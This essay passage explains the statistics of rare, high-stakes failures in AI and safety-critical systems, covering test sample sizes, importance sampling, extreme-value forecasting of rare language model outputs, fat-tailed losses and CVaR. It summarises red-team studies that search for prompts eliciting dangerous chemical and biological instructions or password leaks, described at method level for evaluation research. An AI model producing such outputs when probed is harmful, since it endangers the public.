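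An app that errs on 0.5% of crisis trips meets the 1% standard, but it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 300 trips and so failing the test. An evaluator who wants to allow one error and still claim a rate below 1% needs about 470 crisis trips.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 responses to textbook emergencies, but those responses came from only four scenarios. If each response counts as one trial, the upper bound on its error rate for such cases is 2.3%. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound is 53%. Likewise, 300 trips during one wildfire share the same closed roads and traffic jam, so an evaluator may learn little more from them than from a few trips.

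### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the same arithmetic to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. In 2013, the US death rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

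Some deaths are likely over such a distance, even with safe cars. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, evaluators would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, observing that many would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet.

Less serious harm is much easier to measure. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of human driving, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. A developer could therefore have good evidence about injuries and almost none about deaths. The problem gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car takes longer to produce the failures an evaluator needs to count.

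*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised estimates of this kind by RAND and two car-industry companies for using the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million mile figure, which comes from an exact formula. It barely affects the 8.8 billion mile figure, because the approximation works well with 96 deaths.

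A more important limitation is that Kalra and Paddock treat every mile as an independent trial with the same risk. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, defended their conclusion in a message quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), but pointed out that the argument depends on the system and the way people use it staying the same. If a fleet drove 275 million miles on dry roads, the results would show very little about how safely it drives in snow.

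### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers had already met the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that flight software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would fail once every ten billion hours on average. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of more than a million years to appear in tests of a single copy, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

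Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, assumed that the program is equally likely to fail on every input. They noted that testing would take even longer if the probability of failure changed during a flight, because testers would have to measure it separately at each stage. Their figures therefore underestimate the testing needed for a system that fails more often in emergencies.

Running tests faster than real time shortens testing for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and can process it in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Flight software gains nothing because it receives ten or more inputs a second. A chatbot that gives medical advice is closer to the once-a-day system, since it can answer years' worth of patients' questions in a short time. But someone still has to judge whether each answer is right, and for ChatGPT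 Health that took three physicians.

Another idea is to run three versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. Testers would then only have to verify the one-in-a-million rate for each version. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

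Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others for every version of a program. Multiplying average error rates leaves out the covariance this creates between failures. If two navigation apps each err on 1% of routine trips and 30% of crisis trips, multiplying their averages suggests that both will fail on one trip in about 9,400. In a crisis, both fail on about one trip in 11, even if their errors are otherwise independent. A second AI system that checks the first may therefore offer much less protection in a crisis than its average error rate suggests.

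Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what people can conclude when a program has run for some time without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Testers who want to claim much more than they have observed need other evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers can't conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a program will probably last a million hours unless they essentially believed it before the test.

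A developer's record is one source of such evidence, but it doesn't add much. If *n* earlier products all met a requirement, and each had the same unknown chance of doing so, the probability that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is about 92%, which is encouraging for most purposes but far too low to support a one-in-a-billion claim. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

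Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but people then had to ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that marked the results was correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, though other authors had implied that they had. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

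Language models currently have error rates of several percent on many tasks, so evaluators can measure their ordinary reliability with a few hundred cases. But evaluators usually don't have enough severe cases with known right answers.

### Testing dangerous cases on purpose

Evaluators don't have to wait for crises to turn up in a random sample. They can include more of them and then correct for having done so, a method called importance sampling. Each result gets a weight equal to how common that kind of case is in use, divided by how common it is in the test:

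$$w = \frac{\text{share in use}}{\text{share in test}}$$

Consider a test with 300 routine trips and 300 crisis trips. A routine trip gets a weight of 0.999/0.5, or 1.998, and a crisis trip gets 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the app errs on three routine trips and 90 crisis trips, its error rate in ordinary use is

$$\frac{3 \times 1.998 + 90 \times 0.002}{600} = 1.03\%$$

Multiplying each error by its stakes as well gives an expected harm of 3.01 units per trip. Both figures match the true values given earlier, and finding them took 600 trips instead of hundreds of thousands.

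The correction requires knowing how often crises occur. If they make up one trip in 500 rather than the assumed one in 1,000, the true expected harm is 6.01 units, about twice the estimate. The 30% crisis error rate would still be right, because it doesn't depend on how common crises are. Estimating harm also requires knowing the average stakes, and when losses are fat-tailed, even a large sample may not give an accurate average.

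Importance sampling, like any weighting, can't make up for a kind of case that the test leaves out. The crisis trips also have to resemble real ones, because an evacuation drill on open roads may be much easier than an actual evacuation.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) also point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous, even in a test. This is hardly a concern when a chatbot gives bad advice to an imaginary patient, but it could be if an AI system controls real equipment.

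An evaluator can also search for inputs that make a system fail, for example by having a program alter a prompt until the system fails. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that this can find failures too rare to ever occur in use and miss others that will occur. A developer can fix the failures the search finds, but can't tell how much harm to expect without knowing how common such inputs are.

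### Projecting from near misses

Some correct answers are near misses. When ChatGPT Health received slightly different versions of the same ketoacidosis case, it gave the wrong advice in 5 of 32 responses, so a test with a single response would probably have recorded a success. Jones and colleagues use near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimate the probability that each query produces an unwanted output, measure how it rises among the riskiest queries, and extrapolate the trend to a larger number of queries.

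Invented numbers can show how the projection works. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the unwanted output once in 100 million tries (10⁻⁸), and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the probability will be 10⁻², or 1%, for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries might therefore reveal this risk without producing a single failure.

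To turn the pattern into a straight line, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share *S* of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, the score that one query in *n* should exceed. The justification comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three general patterns. They assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

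In their main experiment, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get a language model to give instructions for making the substance. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The longest projections therefore covered a 900-fold increase in the number of queries. The experiment tested misuse, but the method could also apply to honest mistakes, such as telling an emergency patient to wait.

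The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. For projections from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. Most of the probabilities were so small that the average errors were still less than two percentage points.

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it may persuade a developer to release an unsafe system. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest.

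The method was less direct when Jones and colleagues counted any response that contained useful instructions, because they had to run each query at least 100 times to estimate its probability of producing one. In 75% of cases, they still correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to the millions or billions of queries that real systems receive, but their experiments can't confirm it. Like an average error rate, the forecast also doesn't account for stakes, so an evaluator estimating expected harm would need separate forecasts for cases with different stakes.

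### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts written by real users and marked as toxic in a public dataset. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to about 2,000 was too low by a factor of about 60.

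They identify three sources of error. The ten highest scores vary by chance from one test to the next, which on average makes the forecast too high. The line may also curve beyond the tested range, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, the riskiest queries may belong to a rare kind that is missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low. A random test with no crisis trips has the same problem, because measuring near misses on the way to the shops won't help if the danger comes only from wildfires.

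A better forecasting formula can't solve this problem if a system's results on common cases reveal little about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to be more predictable. They repeatedly split a collection of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, and adjust the model to reduce the difference between the forecast from the small set and the highest scores in the large one.

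A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Training without a safeguard cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum usually ignore any part of the training signal that would raise a risk score.

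With this safeguard, training cut the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the risk of a leak. In a second setting, where a simulated agent had to avoid traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to improve performance did about as well.

A version of the method that changed the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, which means the typical error shrank by less than half. Some earlier attempts had ruined the models' replies. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a leading model. The method also requires a large set of training inputs that includes the rare dangerous kinds, so it can't replace the work of finding them.

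### The same cases in testing and in use

All these methods assume that the cases in the test come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Importance sampling allows the share of crises in the test to differ from their share in use, but only if the evaluator knows both shares and the test crises resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source. They suggest collecting test queries from a small trial release, which would make the test more realistic but wouldn't account for changes after the trial.

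Schwarzer and Niekum measured what can happen when this assumption fails. In the password game, they made forecasts from only the mildest kind of attack and compared them with results on the other kinds. The squared error more than quadrupled, from 3.08 to 13.83. Training the model on the same mismatch brought the error back down, but this required samples of the attacks the model would later face, which nobody has for an unprecedented crisis.

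Checking that new cases look like old ones is only limited reassurance. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, with enough cases, two sets of risk scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ enormously in their highest values. A developer could compare a million of this year's trips with a million of last year's, find no important difference, and still be wrong about the worst trip in a billion.

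The system also has to stay the same throughout testing. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise developers to retest the affected parts whenever they change a model, its instructions or the tools it uses, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. If the app's developer updates its routing software after 300 crisis trips without an error, the count may have to restart from zero.

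## Fat-tailed losses and the black-swan critique

A test of 600 trips was enough to estimate the navigation app's expected harm because every crisis trip had the same known stakes. In real emergencies, the stakes may range from a missed appointment to hundreds of deaths. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a risk engineering professor and former derivatives trader, argues that in many fields the rarest losses make up so much of the total that nobody can estimate the average from past data. If this is true of AI errors, an evaluator could know a system's error rate exactly and still have little idea how much harm to expect.

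### Black swans and games of chance

Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, gives a black swan three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to it, it has an extreme impact, and afterwards people invent explanations that make it look predictable. One of his examples, from *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), is a turkey fed for 1,000 days. Each meal strengthens the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare, until the butcher kills it on day 1,001. The killing surprises the turkey but not the butcher, so whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The wildfire evacuation may be one for an app developer but not for the fire service.

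Surprise can also increase the harm. Taleb notes that if people had expected the tsunami of December 2004, fewer would have lived on the coasts it hit, and those who did would have had a warning system. People don't prepare for an event that every forecaster has missed, which is another reason errors and stakes rise together.

Taleb uses the term "ludic fallacy" for treating real risks like games of chance. Players in a casino know the odds and can lose no more than they bet. Outside a casino, people have to infer the odds from the events they see, and many probability distributions can fit the same events but differ at the extremes. A benchmark resembles a casino game because it has a fixed list of questions and every wrong answer usually loses one point.

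### The fourth quadrant

Taleb (2009), in *Errors, robustness, and the fourth quadrant*, tries to identify where people can trust statistics. A decision has a simple payoff if it depends only on whether something happens, as in a bet on an election. It has a complex payoff if the size of the outcome also matters, as in an epidemic. Outcomes are thin-tailed if no single case can change the total much. Weight is thin-tailed because adding the heaviest person in the world to a group of 1,000 people would barely change their combined weight. Wealth is fat-tailed, since the richest person could easily own more than the whole group.

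| | Simple payoff: does it happen? | Complex payoff: how bad is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thin-tailed outcomes | First quadrant: extremely safe | Second quadrant: safe |
| Fat-tailed outcomes | Third quadrant: safe | Fourth quadrant: dangerous |

A draft of the paper gives the example of a 99% chance of losing no more than $1 million. Even if this forecast is correct, a loss that exceeds $1 million might be $10 million or $100 million.

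Taleb supports the argument with price data on 43 economic variables, such as currencies and commodities. He measured price changes in mean deviations, a unit based on the average size of a variable's moves. Falls of more than 3 units averaged 4.2, falls of more than 10 averaged 14.7, and falls of more than 20 averaged 38.8, although there were only 11 of those. Large crashes therefore have no typical size. The highest human ages, by contrast, are close together, because people can expect fewer further years as they get older. In a developed country, a woman of 79 can expect about ten more years, and a woman of 90 fewer than five.

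Someone can therefore foresee a crisis and still lose heavily in it. According to Taleb, the investment bank Morgan Stanley predicted the credit crisis but needed a rescue because it underestimated the damage. A stress test that simulates a single wildfire of a chosen size has the same weakness. Taleb concludes that in the fourth quadrant people are better off with no model than with just any model, and that they should try to leave it by limiting what they can lose.

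### How much comes from the extremes

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of fat-tailed losses. If *m* is the smallest loss, the probability that a loss *X* exceeds *x* is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{a}$$

The tail index *a* determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Doubling the threshold *x* reduces the number of losses above it to 47% of its previous level when *a* is 1.1, and to 12.5% when *a* is 3. The average loss is *m* × *a*/(*a* − 1) if *a* is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

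Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive the share of the total that comes from the largest events. A loss is among the worst fraction *p* if it exceeds *m* × *p*^(−1/*a*). Losses above any threshold average *a*/(*a* − 1) times that threshold. Multiplying this average by *p* and dividing by the average of all losses gives

$$\text{share} = \frac{p \cdot \frac{a}{a-1}\, m\, p^{-1/a}}{\frac{a}{a-1}\, m} = p^{(a-1)/a}$$

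| Tail index *a* | Share of total from the worst 0.1% of events | Events milder than the average | Average loss above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53% | 93% | 11 times the threshold |
| 1.5 | 10% | 81% | 3 times the threshold |
| 3 | 1% | 70% | 1.5 times the threshold |

The share of events milder than the average is 1 − ((*a* − 1)/*a*)^*a*, found by substituting the average loss for *x* in the first formula.

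When so much of the total comes from so few events, a sample usually gives too low an average. With *a* at 1.1 and a smallest loss of one unit, the true average is 11 units. A sample of 1,000 losses has a 37% chance of containing no event from the worst 0.1%, and such samples average only about 5.1 units. If a sample contains exactly one such event, that event typically has to be at least 11 times the threshold for the worst 0.1% to bring the sample average up to 11, and it has about a 7% chance of being that large. Over many samples, the few with an enormous loss raise the overall average to about the true value, but an evaluator usually has only one sample.

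When losses are fat-tailed, collecting more data makes their average more reliable only very slowly. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares a bell curve with the Pareto distribution behind the saying that 20% of people own 80% of the land. It takes about 100 billion observations from the Pareto distribution to get an average as stable as one from 30 observations of the bell curve.

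A sample also makes extremes look less important than they are, so an evaluator who used one to check whether extremes matter would be falsely reassured. In simulations by Taleb and Douady with *a* at 1.1, the largest 1% of events accounted for an average of 41% of the total in samples of 1,000, compared with a true share of 66%.

Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, point out that managers who share in gains but not losses have an incentive to take risks that usually pay off but occasionally do great damage to others. A developer that always releases the version with the fewest errors on ordinary cases can end up taking similar risks unintentionally.

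### Right about the event, wrong about the loss

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but has bet on a fall. His manager sees a contradiction. The bet makes sense because a fall, though less likely, could be much larger than a rise.

The same confusion can affect estimates of harm. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact probability that a loss will exceed a threshold *K*. Multiplying *K* by that probability understates the expected loss from such losses, because most of them are well above *K*. For Pareto losses with tail exponent *a*, the true figure is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the estimate, or 11 times when *a* is 1.1. If losses follow a bell curve and one in 10,000 exceeds *K*, the true figure is only about 6% higher than the estimate.

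An error rate also counts each answer only as right or wrong. If 1% of 10,000 random, independent cases are errors, the true rate is probably within 0.2 percentage points of that, no matter how much the losses vary. This precision can give false confidence about harm. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb warns that a forecaster can be 99.99% accurate and still go bankrupt.

But his map also implies that some useful questions can still be answered. On each crisis trip, the navigation app either errs or it doesn't, so an evaluator with enough suitable trips can estimate how often it errs in a crisis without knowing how bad the worst crisis could be.

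### When errors rise with fat-tailed stakes

Error rates that rise with the stakes are a separate problem from stakes whose average is hard to estimate. The original navigation app errs more often in crises, but its stakes take only two known values, so anyone who knows the two error rates can calculate the expected harm. If a system instead errs on 1% of cases at every level of stakes, the covariance is zero and the expected harm is 1% of the average stakes. But if those stakes follow a Pareto distribution with *a* = 1.1, the average estimated from a test of 1,000 cases will probably be much too low.

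Fat-tailed stakes and error rates that rise with the stakes compound each other. Suppose stakes follow a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5 and a minimum of one unit, so they average three units. An error loses everything at stake. The error rate grows with the square root of the stakes, from 1% at one unit to 10% at 100 units and 100% at 10,000 units or more, and averages 1.5%. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.045 units of harm per case, but the expected harm is 0.168 units, 3.7 times as much. The 0.1% of cases with the highest stakes hold 10% of the total stakes and cause 59% of the expected harm.

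For stakes up to 10,000 units, the rising error rate makes harm more fat-tailed than the stakes. In this range, the stakes multiplied by the probability of error grow as the stakes to the power of 1.5. Dividing the stakes' tail index by 1.5 gives a tail index of 1 for the product. The average would be infinite at that index, and it stays finite only because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

An organisation may still be able to decide whether to use such a system by comparing its error rates with people's. If the system errs less often than people at every level of stakes, and an error does the same harm whoever makes it, the system causes less expected harm whatever the average stakes are. But the test alone can't show that the system errs less often at stakes higher than any it included.

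### Are losses from AI errors fat-tailed?

In their guide to reliability engineering for AI, Pan and colleagues say heavy-tailed severity is common among AI agents, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. They cite no loss data, so this is closer to expert judgment than measurement. They also suggest estimating risk by multiplying the probability of a violation, such as an unsafe action, by its average severity. If severity is as heavy-tailed as they think, the average from a sample will usually be too low.

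The harm from some AI errors is probably fat-tailed because the events they affect cause fat-tailed losses. Taleb notes that researchers have found fat tails in damage from earthquakes and hurricanes, deaths in wars, and companies' operational losses, among other quantities. The harm from a navigation app that fails during hurricanes could also be fat-tailed.

Other errors have a natural limit. Taleb treats the survival of a single patient as a yes-or-no outcome and makes an exception for epidemics. If a chatbot wrongly tells one person with asthma to stay at home, the error can kill that person but usually nobody else. But if millions of people use the same chatbot, a faulty update could repeat the error many times before anyone notices. Taleb similarly points out that an insurer can cap the payout on every claim, yet many capped claims together can produce a loss almost as open-ended as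 an uncapped one. The tail of AI losses therefore depends partly on how many people rely on the same system and whether its errors occur together.

Loss records could help settle whether a particular use has fat-tailed losses. Analysts could average the losses above $1,000, above $10,000 and above $100,000. If each average were about three times its threshold, the losses would look like a Pareto distribution with *a* at 1.5. If that multiple fell toward one as the threshold rose, they would look thin-tailed.

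Whether losses from AI errors are generally fat-tailed is an open question. Answering it would require records of small losses as well as newsworthy ones. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports often omit how many times a system was used, without which nobody can calculate a rate. Even careful records could mislead, because a fat-tailed distribution looks thin-tailed when the sample contains few extreme losses.

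### Estimating the tail and capping the damage

Statisticians can partly correct a low sample average by estimating the tail index of the losses and calculating the average from it. Taleb recommends this in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* because the index reflects large losses that have not happened yet. Extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues used to forecast rare failures, applies similar reasoning to losses that follow a regular pattern only in the tail.

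The estimated average loss is still sensitive to small errors in the index. With 1,000 losses and a true index of 1.1, the usual estimate of the index has a standard error of about 0.035. An estimate two standard errors too high gives an average loss of 6.9 units instead of 11, and one two standard errors too low gives 34.

Taleb was harsher in the draft of his 2009 paper, where he wrote that extreme value theory had failed completely in the financial crisis. He found that estimates of the index for economic variables were typically off by more than 1, and that even a smaller error could multiply the expected extreme loss more than tenfold. These errors are a strong reason to distrust any single estimate, but a weaker reason to go back to the sample average, because it usually understates the expected loss.

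Damage also has physical limits. A pandemic can't kill more people than there are, and as *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) explains, any upper limit, however high, rules out an infinite average. To account for such a limit, Taleb and Cirillo's *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) uses a logarithm to stretch the range of possible losses until the upper limit disappears, applies extreme value theory to the stretched data, and converts the results back. For deaths in wars, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimated a true average almost three times the historical one when the data included smaller conflicts.

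A cap on losses has to be fairly low to make the average easy to estimate. In the example with *a* at 1.1, capping losses at a million units lowers the true average only from 11 to 8.5, still well above the 5.1 estimated from a sample without an extreme event. A cap of 100 units lowers the average to 4.7, and 1,000 losses would then usually be enough to estimate it to within about 15%.

### Crises that give warning

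The physicist Didier Sornette argues that many crises are partly predictable. He calls events "dragon kings" if they are too large to fit even the fat-tailed pattern of smaller ones. He thinks they have their own causes, such as a bubble in which rising prices attract more and more buyers, and that the build-up can leave detectable signs.

Across Taleb's 43 economic variables, extreme moves in one year did not predict extreme moves in the next. This does not rule out the signs Sornette looks for in the build-up to a particular crash, which could exist even if earlier crashes don't help predict it. The two also disagree less about 2008 than their terms suggest, since Taleb did not consider the banking crisis a black swan for anyone who had looked closely at how banks measured risk.

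If Sornette is right, extrapolating from smaller losses could underestimate the worst ones, even with the correct tail index. But a warning before a crisis would give people time to stop relying on a system that does badly in crises. Its usefulness would depend on the number of false alarms. Suppose warnings appear before 90% of crises and on 5% of ordinary days. If one day in 1,000 is a crisis, fewer than 2% of the warnings would be correct, and people would probably start to ignore them.

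### Surprises in an unchanging world

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that some black swans occur without any change in the world. People may believe a rare event is impossible and misjudge how bad it would be. Their example is Lehman Brothers, which declared bankruptcy within 72 hours. They argue that only investors' perception changed in that time, since the US government's estimate of the bank's capacity to absorb losses stayed at 11.7%.

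Their model describes a person who makes decisions in a world with fixed rules but misperceives its probabilities and rewards. For a single decision, this doesn't change which choice looks best, because better rewards still look better than worse ones. But with three possible situations and two decisions in a row, misperceiving the probabilities can be enough to change the choice. More experience doesn't solve the problem, because the person's estimates settle on the distorted picture rather than on reality.

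Lehman is a weak example because a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, so when they lost it, the bank's actual position got worse. The model's assumption that people give too little weight to rare losses is also doubtful. In the paper's own insurance example, most people would pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the average loss is only 10.

The hypothesis is more convincing for people who rely on an AI system and know only its average accuracy. A driver who hears that a navigation app is right 98.97% of the time may assume it won't fail in a wildfire, even if the app errs on 30% of trips during the fires that occur every summer. Publishing the 30% figure would correct that belief without anyone having to predict the next fire.

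## Scoring systems by their performance in the tail

Tail-weighted evaluation is any scoring method that gives rare or severe cases more weight than their frequency would. Publishing the navigation app's 30% crisis error rate beside its 1.03% overall rate would be a simple example. Other methods combine severe cases with the rest in a single score. Each requires the evaluator to know something in advance, such as how much harm an error does or which cases are rare, and each leaves some way to score well without reducing harm.

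### Putting a price on each error

The stakes-weighted error rate counts every case by what it puts at risk. If a system can make only two kinds of error, an evaluator can do much the same with two prices. For software that flags mammograms for possible cancer, the expected cost per patient is

$$C = c_{\text{miss}}\,P(\text{miss}) + c_{\text{alarm}}\,P(\text{false alarm})$$

The prices also determine when the software should raise an alarm. If it gives a scan a probability *p* of cancer, staying silent costs *p* × *c*(miss) on average, and flagging the scan costs (1 − *p*) × *c*(alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

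$$p > \frac{c_{\text{alarm}}}{c_{\text{alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed cancer and a false alarm cost the same, the software should flag a woman when her risk of cancer is above 50%, which also gives the highest accuracy. With the figures from Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, about $1 million for a missed cancer and $1,200 for a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.12%. If five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, the average risk is 0.5%, so the software would flag every woman whose scan didn't lower her risk to about a quarter of the average. It would call back a great many healthy women. If the $1 million figure, which comes from litigated cases, is ten times too high, the threshold should be 1.2%.

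Azhir and colleagues point out that tables of such costs are often missing or disputed, and that fixed penalties are too rigid when circumstances change. They suggest training medical AI with each case weighted by the sum of the patient's risk of death, the case's research value, and an adjustment for underserved groups. A score built on those weights would no longer measure expected harm to patients, since a case could count heavily because of its research value.

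### Reporting rare cases separately

People who can't agree on prices can still agree to publish results for rare cases on their own. Azhir and colleagues define a Rare Case Performance Gap:

$$\text{RCPG} = P_{\text{common}} - P_{\text{rare}}$$

Here *P* is any measure of performance, such as accuracy. The original app is right on 99% of routine trips and 70% of crisis trips, so its gap is 29 percentage points. A second measure, the Rare-Case Calibration Error, compares how confident a system is on rare cases with how often it is right:

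$$\text{RCCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rare, confidence}) - \text{confidence}|\,\big]$$

If the app reported 95% confidence in every crisis route, this error would be 25 percentage points. A driver who sees "95%" has little reason to look for another road.

A developer can shrink the performance gap by making the system worse at common cases. An app that errs on 30% of all trips has no gap at all. Azhir and colleagues warn of a "reverse" fallacy of this kind, in which too much attention to rare patients harms the common ones. They recommend training a system to minimise

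$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{common}}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{rare}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{common}} \ge P_{\text{baseline}}$$

The number *λ* sets how heavily errors on rare cases count, and the condition keeps performance on common cases from falling below a chosen level. They prefer this to training against the worst of a set of plausible populations, because they think that could sacrifice too much performance under common conditions.

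Someone also has to decide which cases are rare enough to track. Azhir and colleagues propose a Rarity Index, which divides a score for clinical importance by the condition's prevalence, and give 100 as an example of a cut-off. If the importance score runs from 0 to 1, a condition that affects one patient in 20 could never qualify, however deadly it was, because its index could not exceed 20. A condition that affects one patient in 100,000 would qualify with any score above 0.001. The index can help to find conditions that an average hides, but it would be a poor way to rank them by harm, because expected harm rises with prevalence while the index falls.

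### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, doesn't need a list of rare cases. It is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of all cases, so the evaluator needs only a loss for each case and a choice of fraction. Write *L* for the loss on a trip, *q* for the fraction, and *v* for the smallest loss within it, which is the Value-at-Risk that banks forecast. Then

$$\text{CVaR}_q = v + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L - v,\,0)]}{q}$$

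Crisis trips make up 0.1% of all trips, and the original app errs on 30% of them, so it causes a loss of 10,000 units on 0.03% of trips. It causes a loss of one unit on another 1% or so, and none on the rest. The worst 1% of trips therefore includes all the crisis errors, and the remainder are routine errors. So *v* is 1, and CVaR is 1 + 0.0003 × 9,999 / 0.01, or about 301. For the worst 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 3,001.

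| Worst fraction of trips | Original app | Updated app | Careful in crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips (the mean) | 3.01 | 4.00 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 30 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 301 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 3,001 | 4,001 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 101 |

Each column shows a single app, but its CVaR changes with the fraction of trips used, so a CVaR figure can't be interpreted without that fraction. Nearly all the original app's harm comes from 0.03% of trips, so cutting the fraction to a tenth makes the average harm about ten times higher, until the fraction contains only crisis errors. At 0.01%, the original and updated apps have the same CVaR, although the updated one does a third more harm.

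CVaR also doesn't measure anything outside the worst fraction. If the original app got every routine trip wrong, its CVaR would still be 301 at the 1% level and 3,001 at the 0.1% level. An evaluator who reports CVaR should therefore report the mean as well. CVaR is still useful because the mean doesn't show whether losses are spread evenly or concentrated in a few trips. An app with a loss of 3.01 units on every trip would have the same mean as the original, but its CVaR would be 3.01 at every level. Drivers who can tolerate small delays but not a disaster would prefer this second app.

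The score also depends on how CVaR is defined. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) recommends CVaR for clinical AI and describes it as the expected harm among the worst 5% of "prediction failures". For the original app, the worst 5% of failures average about 5,800 units, while the worst 5% of trips average 60. The paper's formula averages all losses at or above the Value-at-Risk. It gives about 292.5 at both the 1% and the 0.1% level, because so many trips tie at a loss of one unit. When losses vary smoothly, this formula gives the same result as averaging over the worst 1% or 0.1% of trips.

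Chakraborty illustrates the case for CVaR with a 12-month simulation of a model that predicts patients' risk as the patients slowly change. The model ranked patients by risk equally well throughout, but its average loss over the worst 5% rose from 0.08 to 0.28, crossing a preset safety limit by the sixth month. The simulation shows that such a decline is possible, but not how common it is in hospitals.

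Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki used CVaR to choose the threshold at which mammogram software raises an alarm. In their case study, the most accurate threshold had a CVaR 77% higher than the lowest achievable in screening, and 297% higher in diagnostic use. They also prove that once a model has degraded, moving the threshold can't bring its tail risk back down to the old level, so restoring that level requires retraining.

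### A reliability profile for AI agents

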